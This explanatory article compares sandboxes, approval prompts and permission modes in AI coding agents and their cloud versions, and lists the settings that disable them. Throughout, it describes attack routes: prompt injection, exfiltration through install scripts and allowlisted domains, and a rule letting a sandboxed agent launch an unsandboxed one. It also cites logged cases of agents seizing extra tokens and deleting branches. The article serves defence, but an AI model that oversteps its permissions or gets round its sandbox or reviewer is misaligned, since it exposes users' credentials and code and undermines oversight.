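# Sandboxes in AI coding agents and the settings that switch them off

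## How agents run code, and what sandboxes and approvals each control

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent searches the project, changes the code and runs the test suite to check the change. Some agents run those commands on the vendor's servers, while others run them on the developer's own computer, which also has the developer's documents, saved passwords and access to company systems.

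Two kinds of control limit the damage an agent's commands can do. An approval step determines whether a command runs. A sandbox is a technically enforced limit on the files, network and system functions a running command can reach. Claude Code and Codex have both controls, and they let people working on their own machines switch either one off. A developer's protection therefore depends on the product's defaults and on which of them the developer has changed.

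### The loop

A language model only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, a program that carries out the actions the model requests and applies the user's permissions. Claude Code is one such harness; according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it gives the model its tools and manages the information the model receives. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, uses "harness" for the whole runtime environment around a model and treats sandboxing and human approval as separate dimensions of its design.

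In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as reading a file or running `npm test` in the shell. The harness checks the request against its rules, performs the action, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. A University of Virginia course page gives this loop in pseudocode, which ends when the model replies with plain text and no tool calls. Fixing a failing test might take half a dozen turns, in which the agent runs the suite, reads the error, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the suite again.

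On a developer's own machine, a coding agent runs ordinary commands. Anthropic tells users that the agent can run anything they could run from the command line, including package managers, system utilities and scripts. The output also comes back to the model as text, so when a command prints a README file, a sentence written by a stranger can enter the same conversation as the user's request.

Asking the model to be careful is a weak safeguard, because it only influences which tool calls the model produces. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, the harness enforces permission rules, not the model. An instruction such as "never touch the production database" makes a bad command less likely, but a harness rule against the command blocks it even when the model produces it.

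### Why an action goes wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action and illustrates some with examples from the company's internal incident log.

An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it listed the branches on the remote server and issued a delete command. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to redirect it. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its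 own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

Human reviewers have the most trouble with overeagerness because the action looks like sensible problem-solving that goes one step too far. A sandbox applies the same limits in all four cases, regardless of the agent's motive, but it doesn't prevent harm within those limits. If the sandbox allows connections to the company's code server and the agent has valid credentials, the mistaken branch deletion goes through.

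### Deciding whether a command runs

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one action before it runs. A permission mode sets which actions run without a prompt and who or what reviews the rest. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode allows file edits without a prompt but still requires approval for most commands. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The `bypassPermissions` mode runs nearly everything without review.

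Saved rules apply in addition to the permission mode. In Anthropic's developer kit, which exposes Claude Code's loop to other applications, deny rules are checked first, and a matching one blocks the call in every mode. The permission mode applies next, followed by any allow rule (a saved rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt). If none of these settles the call, it goes out for a decision.

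Approval prompts have two weaknesses. The first is approval fatigue, in which users tend to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual prompts. The second affects even users who read every prompt carefully, because a prompt shows a command but not the other programs that command may start. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert gives the example of `npm install`, where a person judges only the line they see but the risk comes from everything it runs.

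### Limiting what a command can reach

The operating system enforces a sandbox on the running process, regardless of how the command is written. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Programs that the command starts inherit the limits, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives git, package managers and test runners as examples for Codex. The same page calls sandboxing and approvals "different controls": the sandbox sets the boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it.

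Isolation comes in several strengths, and each leaves something shared with the user's machine.

The lightest kind of sandbox is per-command, in which the harness starts each shell command under restrictions built into the operating system. On macOS, Seatbelt runs the command under a profile of permitted operations. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the system, in which some directories are read-only or missing and the network may be absent. Two kernel features can restrict the command further. Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the file system, and seccomp filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default on Linux. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with seccomp as an optional addition. Windows support differs between products.

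Claude Code, for example, limits network access by sending a sandboxed command's connections through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each connection's hostname against a list of allowed domains. On Linux, according to Anthropic, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside, so the proxy is its only way out. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

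A command in a per-command sandbox still uses the host's kernel and works on the real project folder. By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing far more than reading, so a sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Parts of the agent also run outside the sandbox, including the built-in file tools, hooks (scripts that the harness triggers at set points) and local MCP servers (helper programs that connect the agent to other services). Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate package that applies the same restrictions to the whole agent process, including these parts.

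A container goes further and gives the agent its own file tree and installed software. Many teams use a dev container, which holds the whole development environment and is defined by a file in the code repository. The container still shares the host's kernel, and the user normally mounts the project folder inside it with write access. The agent can also reach any credentials the user puts in the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a dev container with Codex's own sandbox off, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including the user's Codex login.

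A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic rates it the strongest separation of the options it compares. It shares only the network connection and whatever the user copies or synchronises into it with the user's computer. An agent on a vendor's server has no access to the user's disk. It works with the repository and whatever else the user has supplied. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a credential with narrower permissions.

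The harness sends prompts and the files the agent reads to the model provider at all of these levels, sandboxed or not. At any level where the agent can write to the real project folder, it can leave code there that the developer later runs with full access.

### One package install under four settings

Approvals control whether a command runs, and a sandbox controls what it can access, so a user can have both, either one or neither. A single command is enough to compare the four cases.

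Suppose the agent proposes running `npm install` to add a package. Package managers can run a script that comes with the package, and in this case the script reads the developer's SSH private key, a file that proves the developer's identity to other computers, and sends it to an attacker's server. The command looks the same whether the model chose the package on its own or followed a recommendation planted on a web page. In the table, "sandbox on" means that the command can write only within the project and connect only to approved hosts.

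| Approval prompts | Sandbox | Example of settings | What happens to the key |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| On | Off | Claude Code in Manual mode, sandbox not enabled | The user sees the install command. If they approve it, the script reads the key and sends it. |
| Off | Off | Codex with `--yolo`; Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and no isolation | The script reads the key and sends it, and nobody has seen the command first. |
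| On | On | Claude Code's sandbox in its "regular permissions" setting | The user approves the install. The script reads the key, but its connection to an unfamiliar host needs a separate decision. |
| Off | On | Codex with `--sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval never` | The command runs without a prompt, and the attempt to send the key fails at the boundary. |

Approval prompts help when the command itself looks wrong, such as a deletion on a remote server. They add little for a package install. If prompts are the only protection, the user can catch a harmful package only by knowing something about it that the prompt doesn't show.

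In the sandboxed rows, the install still needs some network access to download files. By default, Codex keeps the network off and asks for approval when a command needs it. A user who approves unrestricted access for the install also lets the script send the key out. With approvals set to `never`, both the install and the theft fail. Claude Code's proxy lets a user allow the package registry and still block the attacker's server. But by default the proxy checks only the hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a script could still upload the key to an account on an allowed site.

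The two controls are also less independent in practice than they appear in the table. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, according to Anthropic, sandboxed commands may connect to hosts outside the allowed list unless the user or an administrator has locked that list. A command that fails inside the sandbox can also run again outside it without a prompt. A user who combines this mode with the per-command sandbox and changes no other settings therefore does not get the protection described in the last row.

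### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Take the same script and remove one half of the sandbox at a time.

With file limits on and the network open, the script can upload anything it is allowed to read. Claude Code's default lets it read the SSH key, so nothing prevents the upload. The user can add a rule that blocks reads of the SSH folder, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a similar rule for Codex. This protects the key, but the project's source code and any access tokens in the command's environment remain exposed, because such rules cover only the locations the user remembers to list.

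If network limits are on but file limits are off, the script cannot send the key immediately, but it can arrange to send it later. It adds a line to the shell's startup file, and that line runs outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the developer opens a terminal. Anthropic warns about this in its description of the setting that turns off file isolation. It also warns that a command could change executables or the agent's own settings file to widen its access on the next run.

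Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, also concluded that effective sandboxing requires both kinds of isolation. It claimed that with both in place, even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation is more guarded, and rightly so, because any setup that allows egress (network traffic out of the sandbox) can still leak data that the agent can read.

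### Different ways of opting out

When developers say that they run an agent with the safety off, they may mean any of several settings, which remove different things.

A skip-approvals mode lets actions run without prompts or review. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag and Codex's `--ask-for-approval never` both do this, but neither removes a container or virtual machine around the agent. Anthropic tells users to run its flag only inside a container, a virtual machine or the package that wraps the whole process. Having a second model decide whether to approve actions is a smaller change, since the model still reviews them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls its version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

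Without a sandbox, commands run with the user's full access to the machine. Codex's `danger-full-access` setting turns off the sandbox but can leave approval prompts on, while the `--yolo` flag turns off both. Claude Code's per-command sandbox is off until the user enables it. The user can then exempt particular commands, which run with full access even while the sandbox is on.

Broad allow rules are harder to notice because the session still displays a mode that requires approval. A developer who tires of approving Python scripts can save a rule that permits every command beginning with `python`. Since a Python script can do anything the user can do, this rule permits nearly everything. Anthropic lists blanket shell access, unrestricted interpreters and package managers' run commands among the rules known to grant arbitrary code execution, and says that many users set up such rules for convenience.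 In Claude Code, if a command fails inside the sandbox, a matching allow rule also approves retrying it outside, so one saved rule can remove both the approval prompt and the sandbox for that command. Codex rules can also let chosen commands run outside its sandbox.

Finally, a user can open the network without changing any other setting. In Codex, one line of configuration gives sandboxed commands network access, which is unrestricted unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature. A single wildcard in the proxy's list of allowed domains has almost the same effect for public sites. The approval prompts still appear and the file limits still apply, but the package script from the example can now send out anything it can read.

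## Hosted code interpreters and cloud agents: isolation users cannot switch off

When someone asks ChatGPT to analyse a spreadsheet, the model writes a Python script, a container on OpenAI's servers runs it, and the chat shows the result. The user doesn't choose the sandbox and has no setting to run the script on their own machine instead. Cloud coding agents work the same way, but on a whole repository instead of a spreadsheet.

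### Code interpreters in chat products

OpenAI released Code Interpreter as a plugin in 2023 and later renamed it Advanced Data Analysis, according to Coursera. OpenAI describes the environment as a stateful Jupyter notebook, so variables from one piece of code stay in memory for the next. The service keeps uploaded and generated files in a temporary folder, which it clears after the session ends. Developers who use the tool through OpenAI's API get a container that expires after 20 minutes of inactivity, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*.

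Network access in ChatGPT's container has changed more than once. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, by Willison (2026), a programmer who documents AI tools on his blog, reports that the container had gained these abilities and that he could find no documentation for them. His tests, in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, showed that network access was still restricted. Ordinary web requests from Python failed. Package managers worked only through OpenAI's internal registry proxies, and a separate download function fetched selected public addresses. By late August, package installation appeared to have stopped working in ordinary chats.

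Claude and Gemini have similar tools that run code on the vendor's servers. In their 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic described a container with no internet access, and Google described a Python environment that stops after 30 seconds and does not allow extra libraries.

OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users a more open environment. Willison notes that it announced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, on 9 July 2026. In the cloud, Work can clone repositories, install dependencies and contact outside servers. Desktop users can also choose a local mode that works directly on their files and applications, according to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*. Users cannot remove the container from a cloud task, but they can run the task on their own computer instead.

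### Codex cloud: credentials first, then the agent

A local agent often has credentials and a network connection while the model is choosing commands. Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, withholds both from the agent by default. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first creates a container and checks out the repository at the chosen branch. It then runs the user's setup script with internet access and any secrets the user has stored, such as a token for a private package registry. Before starting the agent, it removes the secrets and applies the environment's internet setting, which is off by default. The agent edits files and runs checks, then shows the user an answer and a diff, a line-by-line list of the changes. The user can then open a pull request to propose merging the changes into the project.

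This order protects the secrets from prompt injection. The container holds them only while it runs a script fixed in advance. They are removed and the network is closed before the agent can read a README with planted instructions.

Setup is still vulnerable if a project already lists a malicious package as a dependency, because the package's install script runs with full internet access and can read the stored secrets. Users can also accidentally leave credentials available after the cut-off. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so the agent can read a token that someone saved as a variable instead of a secret. A setup script that writes a token into a configuration file presumably leaves a copy there too. Codex caches the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and in Business and Enterprise workspaces everyone with access to the environment shares that cache.

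Removing secrets also breaks some legitimate work. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer complained that Codex could not build or test Go projects with private dependencies. Another user explained that commands such as `go mod download` fail during the task because Codex loses internet access when setup ends.

### Claude's cloud sessions and the credential proxy

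Each of Anthropic's cloud sessions runs in a fresh Ubuntu virtual machine with the user's repository cloned into it. Anthropic keeps important credentials outside the machine throughout the session. While the agent works, a new environment has "Limited" network access, which covers package registries and other sites on a default list of more than 100 entries. The user can replace that list, close the network or open it to any domain.

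A credential proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox. Git sends requests from inside the sandbox with a substitute credential, which the proxy checks and swaps for the real token before forwarding the request. A malicious script can therefore search every file and variable in the sandbox without finding the token.

All GitHub traffic passes through the proxy, so it can also block particular actions. It rejects branch deletions, so it would have blocked the mistaken clean-up in Anthropic's incident log. It also rejects GitHub API requests for repositories the user has not attached to the session.

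Anthropic has dropped its restriction on which branches a session can push to. When it launched the service in October 2025, it said the proxy checked that a session was pushing only to its configured branch. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described a similar limit in July 2026. The current documentation says the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, and it directs users to GitHub's branch protection rules. A session can therefore push to a project's main branch unless someone has set up GitHub to prevent it.

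Over the same period, Anthropic extended the proxy method to other services. In July its cloud environments had no store for secrets. Users can now save an API key as a "network secret", which a proxy attaches to requests to the hosts they name. The agent can use the key without being able to read it, so a prompt injection could not steal the key to a billing service, for example, but could make the agent send requests that the service accepts as the user's. Adding a secret for a host generally lets the session reach that host, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block it.

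### What users can still loosen

Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, is more permissive. It runs each cloud agent in its own isolated virtual machine on Amazon's infrastructure, with internet access by default. The editor's approval settings apply only to local agents, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Cloud agents run every terminal command automatically and never ask the user to approve an action. Cursor acknowledges that this creates a risk of attackers tricking an agent into uploading code to a malicious website.

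GitHub puts a firewall around its Copilot cloud agent. The default allowlist lets the agent download dependencies. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request the agent is creating. Kiro, another coding tool with a hosted agent, offers three levels of network access. The narrowest level in Kiro's *Internet Access* still lets the agent clone repositories and open pull requests.

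| Product | Network during the agent's work, by default | What the user can change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex cloud | Off | Allow chosen domains or the whole internet; limit the types of request |
| Claude cloud sessions | Allowlisted domains | Close the network, write a new list or allow any domain |
| Cursor cloud agents | Open | Restrict the domains |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Allowlisted domains | Change which domains and addresses the agent can reach |

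As with Claude Code's local proxy, data can still leave through an account on an allowed site, and the hosted lists are broad. Claude's default list includes every subdomain of `amazonaws.com`, where anyone, including an attacker, can rent storage. Codex's "Common dependencies" preset includes GitHub and Microsoft's Azure. PromptArmor, a security company, says that researchers have demonstrated ways to extract data through this preset and that they still work. The claim comes from a vendor, but it is plausible for a list this broad. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option to further restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry a short secret in its web address.

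Lists of allowed domains also grow as people add tools. The code review company CodeRabbit, for example, tells customers to add its domains to their Claude environments.

Some connections in Claude's cloud sessions bypass the domain list. If a user enables a connector to an outside service, its traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, and the list does not control it. Even with network access set to "None", the session can communicate with the Anthropic API, and Anthropic warns that this may allow data to leave the machine.

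Users can also undo the credential proxy's protection by setting their own GitHub token as an environment variable. The real token then enters the virtual machine, where any command can read it. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* said that a session could access any repository the connected GitHub account could see, including those where the user had not installed Claude's GitHub app. Anthropic advised restricting the account on GitHub itself.

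Signed-in websites raise a similar problem in ChatGPT Work. Its cloud browser does not use the accounts signed in on the user's device, but OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns that a sign-in for one task may remain active for later ones. A prompt injection in a later task could then gain access to an account that is still signed in.

### Leaked data and changed code

OpenAI illustrates the danger of internet access with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue containing a script that supposedly reproduces the bug. When the agent runs the script, it sends the repository's latest commit to an outside server. The upload fails if the network is off but succeeds with unrestricted access, even though the script never touches the user's computer. When OpenAI first offered internet access in Codex cloud in June 2025, Willison called the attack "instant exfiltration"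 and thought it sensible that access was off by default.

A destructive command is much less serious in these products than on a laptop, because it affects a copy of the repository on a machine the vendor can replace.

However, the code an agent writes is meant to leave the sandbox. An agent that has followed a planted instruction can put a back door in a pull request, and the back door will have the same access as the finished program. OpenAI tells users to always review Codex's output and work log. In a product with no approval prompts, that review may be the only human check, and it comes after the agent has finished.

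An agent confined to a virtual machine could still change a live system before anyone reviews its work. Claude can watch a pull request, push fixes and reply to reviewers' comments from the user's GitHub account. In some repositories, a comment can start automated jobs, including ones that deploy infrastructure, and Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can trigger them.

Cloud isolation protects the user's computer only while the work stays in the cloud. Claude Code's `--teleport` command brings a session's conversation, and usually its branch, into the developer's terminal. The agent and any code the developer tests there then run under the local settings.

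### Why vendors make this isolation compulsory

A developer who turns off a sandbox on their own laptop mostly puts their own files and accounts at risk. Turning one off on a vendor's server would endanger the vendor's systems and other customers' code, so no vendor could sensibly let a customer do it. OpenAI says its cloud containers prevent access to the user's own computer and to "unrelated data", which would include other customers' work.

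This explanation is an inference from how the products work, but their network settings support it. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users open internet access fully, but at every access level they send the sandbox's outbound internet traffic through a security proxy meant to prevent abuse. The vendors keep control of the limits that protect themselves and outsiders, and let users decide how much risk to take with their own code.

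Anthropic's self-hosted option fits the same pattern. An organisation can run Claude's cloud sessions on its own infrastructure, and Anthropic then makes that organisation responsible for isolation, network limits and git credentials.

### What users give up

A cloud agent starts without parts of the developer's working environment. Claude's cloud sessions normally clone the repository from GitHub, so they lack commits that exist only on the laptop, personal settings and locally installed tools. As of July 2026, sessions also could not use sign-ins that need a browser, such as Amazon's single sign-on. The user gets no shell in the virtual machine and must ask Claude to run each command. The machine has about 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, which is too little for some large builds.

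Users can upload a repository from GitLab or Bitbucket, but a session in an Anthropic-hosted environment cannot push results back to either. For GitHub projects, the proxy blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces, so common commands such as `gh pr` fail inside the session.

The developer also has to put the code on someone else's computer. Cursor stores it on the virtual machine's disk for as long as the agent remains accessible. When Claude Code uploads a local repository directly, the upload can include the history of every branch. On macOS and Linux it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of credentials, such as `.env`, but on native Windows it uploads changes to tracked files whatever their names. Organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data cannot use its cloud sessions.

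## OpenAI Codex: a local sandbox that is on by default

Codex also runs on the developer's own computer, as a command-line program, a code editor extension or part of the ChatGPT desktop app. The local version runs in a sandbox by default, but unlike Codex cloud, it lets users turn the sandbox off by changing a setting.

### Two settings and their defaults

The sandbox mode controls what Codex's commands can access. In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write` mode, it can edit files and run commands in the workspace, which consists of the current folder and temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Network access stays off. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the file and network limits.

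The approval policy controls when Codex stops to ask for permission. Under `on-request`, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask and is limited to the access it has. A "granular" policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the rest. For example, a team could keep prompts for leaving the sandbox but refuse requests from MCP servers.

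OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`, a pair it calls Auto, for version-controlled folders. For other folders it recommends `read-only`, presumably because the user has no saved history for undoing a bad edit. Codex may start in `read-only` until the user marks the folder as trusted. Course slides from UT Austin list Auto as the default on a fresh installation. A September 2026 copy of OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, calls the same pair "Ask for approval" and recommends starting with it for most tasks.

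OpenAI is replacing the sandbox modes with named permission profiles. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists built-in profiles such as `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, which set much the same limits as the older modes. Users can also define their own profiles.

OpenAI has also reduced the number of approval policies. In February 2026 it deprecated `on-failure`. According to the commit message, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a project derived from Codex, this policy generally performed worse than `on-request`, and OpenAI wanted fewer, better-working configurations. In August it retired `untrusted`, under which Codex asked for approval before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports that a session with the old setting now stops with an error.

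Users who want to approve each command in a writable workspace must now use less direct methods. They can mark the whole project as untrusted, which makes Codex ask about every command that no saved rule allows, or switch to the `read-only` sandbox.

### From the sandbox to a prompt

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test, and the fix needs a new package. Without asking, Codex runs `npm test` inside the sandbox and edits the source files. It then needs to download the package with `npm install`, but the sandbox has no network access, so Codex asks for permission to run the command outside it.

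The user can approve that one action or, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), that type of action for the rest of the session. They can also save the command to an allow list, which Codex keeps in a rules file for later sessions. According to OpenAI's rules documentation, which Crosley quotes, an `allow` rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A `prompt` rule makes Codex ask every time, and a `forbidden` rule blocks the command. If several rules match, the most restrictive one applies.

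This design produces far fewer prompts than asking about every command, but each approval grants more access. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent guide to changes in the tool, lists reading as unrestricted in `workspace-write`. A malicious `npm install` can therefore read the developer's SSH key, and only the network limit stops it from sending the key elsewhere. A user who approves the install out of habit removes that limit.

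Users can often avoid this choice by widening the sandbox slightly. The `--add-dir` option, described in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), makes one more folder writable for a session. The agent can also search the web while its commands have no network access. By default, it searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces its exposure to instructions planted on live pages.

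Tools that connect Codex to other services follow a separate rule. Codex always requires approval for any action labelled as destructive in the tool, so this protection depends on the tool's developer labelling actions correctly.

### Folders that stay read-only

Codex keeps some folders read-only even in a writable workspace. It protects `.git` and everything inside it, including the project's history and git settings. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. It also protects `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold instructions and configuration for agents, when those folders exist.

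Without these exceptions, a sandboxed command could prepare an attack for later. Git can run scripts called hooks when a developer commits or merges code, and those hooks are stored in `.git` by default. A command could add a hook there that would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer used git in their own terminal. With write access to `.codex`, a command could loosen the rules for a later session.

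The protection also interferes with ordinary work, because committing writes to `.git`. An agent has to ask before committing unless the user has already allowed the command.

The list of protected folders covers only a few known routes, and the project's build scripts and tests remain writable.

### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

On macOS, Codex starts each command through `sandbox-exec`, using a Seatbelt profile that matches the chosen sandbox mode. `sandbox-exec` comes with macOS, so the user doesn't have to install anything.

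OpenAI tells Linux users to install bubblewrap. If Codex can't find it, it tries a bundled helper, which works only if the system lets ordinary users create isolated namespaces. Codex shows a warning at startup when bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create a namespace. On Ubuntu 24.04, the warning can persist even after the user installs bubblewrap, because a security feature called AppArmor blocks the namespace. OpenAI recommends loading an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap. As a last resort, it offers a command that lifts AppArmor's restriction on namespaces for every program on the computer.

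The Linux sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container that blocks the system functions it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container itself restrictive enough and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`.

Windows users can run Codex in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, where it uses the Linux sandbox, or in PowerShell, where it uses a separate Windows sandbox. OpenAI was still repairing the Windows sandbox in November 2026, when it fixed how the sandbox handled certain program paths and preserved file permissions (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

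Other bugs have weakened the sandbox itself. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that before version 0.150.0, the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to some paths whose permissions they could not determine. They now block those paths. The guide takes this from another website, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own notes. OpenAI itself reported in November that it had fixed "child threads losing existing sandbox restrictions". Child threads are tasks that one Codex session starts from another, so a user could have kept the default in the main session while part of the work ran with weaker limits. The notes don't give the number of users affected.

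The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under the same restrictions as the agent's commands, so users can check that writing outside the workspace fails.

### Skipping prompts or removing the sandbox

Codex users can avoid interruptions without giving up the sandbox. The table compares the main settings.

| Setting | Sandbox | When the agent needs more access |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Auto, the usual default | On | Codex asks the user |
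| Auto-review | On | A second agent decides |
| `workspace-write` with `never` | On | The action fails, and Codex tries to work within its limits |
| `danger-full-access` with `on-request` | Off | Commands already have full access, so few prompts remain |
| `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` | Off | Commands already have full access, and Codex never asks |

The `never` setting skips prompts but leaves the operating system's limits in place. The `--yolo` flag removes both, so only something outside Codex, such as a container, can still stop a harmful command. OpenAI marks the flag "not recommended". The flag also changes the default for web search from the stored index to live results, so the agent reads more untrusted text while its commands have full access to the machine.

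The fourth row used to have a stricter version, in which a user could turn off the sandbox but set the approval policy to `untrusted`, and Codex would ask before each command that could change something. Crosley points out that `on-request` does not replace this. Under `on-request`, Codex usually asks before leaving the sandbox or using the network, but neither needs permission with full access. Some prompts can still appear, including those from saved rules, but a user who wants to check every command has to write rules for that.

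Automated jobs, which have nobody to answer prompts, don't need `--yolo` either. Crosley gives a command for such jobs that sets the sandbox to `workspace-write` and approvals to `never`. A job that needs to download packages can enable network access separately and keep the limits on writing files.

An older shortcut, `--full-auto`, was less dangerous than its name suggested. An early version of Codex used the name for a mode that approved actions automatically inside a sandbox with no network access. OpenAI later described the flag as its lower-risk preset for local automation, with `on-request` approvals, whereas *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* describes it as free of prompts. In both descriptions, the sandbox stayed on. OpenAI deprecated the flag in version 0.128.0 and had removed it from a test version by the end of August 2026. Users now have to choose the sandbox mode and approval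 policy by name, which makes it harder to confuse a shortcut that keeps the sandbox on with one that turns it off.

### Auto-review: a second agent at the boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for people who wanted fewer prompts and might otherwise have chosen full access. The main agent stays in the same sandbox. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent.

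According to OpenAI, the reviewer usually sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can inspect files for more context but rarely does. It has instructions to check for leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions.

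The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions that the policy allows. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer must refuse critical-risk actions. If the review ends in an error or times out, the action does not run.

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the main agent the reason. It tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to try to reach the same result by a workaround. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the turn's last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

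*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports OpenAI's results and illustrates the system with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the main agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI reports roughly 200 times fewer interruptions overall.

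Trębacz and colleagues used a sample of real internal requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This figure shows how rarely the reviewer rejects requests that users approve. It doesn't show whether the requests were safe, because users may have approved some of them without reading them.

Harmful actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the researchers tested safety on artificial or partly artificial cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent went further than it should. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering with data. The researchers say that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block and that they often agreed with the reviewer.

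In a harder test of whole task records, the reviewer flagged at least one action in 96.1% of them. A record counted as caught even if the reviewer had allowed an earlier harmful step.

OpenAI built the reviewer and designed these tests, and it did not report how well people would have done on the same cases. The results therefore support the claim that Auto-review is safer than full access, where nothing outside the model checks its actions, but they don't establish whether it is safer than a developer who reads each prompt carefully. Trębacz and colleagues also report that attackers in their own tests misled the reviewer into approving some commands. The reviewer can't catch harm that the agent does inside the sandbox, because it checks only requests to cross the boundary.

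Auto-review is off by default. The reviewer setting starts as `user`, and the desktop app shows Auto-review and full access in its permissions menu only after someone enables them in the settings. Command-line users have been able to turn on Auto-review with the `--approve-for-me` flag since version 0.147.0 in August 2026 (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026). Release notes from 27 October to 18 November list no change to the default.

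Within OpenAI, however, Auto-review already accounted for most Codex desktop use by the end of April, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes). The company also uses an administrator's file, `requirements.toml`, to keep its staff's sessions inside the sandbox.

The extra reviews use more computing. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that Auto-review used far more turns than the models the team had chosen. The dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month across all models. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to allow specific safe commands or folders.

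### How people get around the default

OpenAI has not published how many Codex users choose full access. Trębacz and colleagues say that the default restrictions frustrate users and often make long background tasks impossible, because the agent may stop for an ordinary web request or a simple Python script. They list switching to full access as one result. GitClear's *Codex* records that OpenAI added a warning for people who enable full access. Neither source reports how often users enable it.

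The evidence about saved rules is better. The researchers found that "a sizable minority of users" in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so a sandboxed Codex session could start a second one with no sandbox and no prompts. A count of people in full-access mode would not have included these OpenAI employees.

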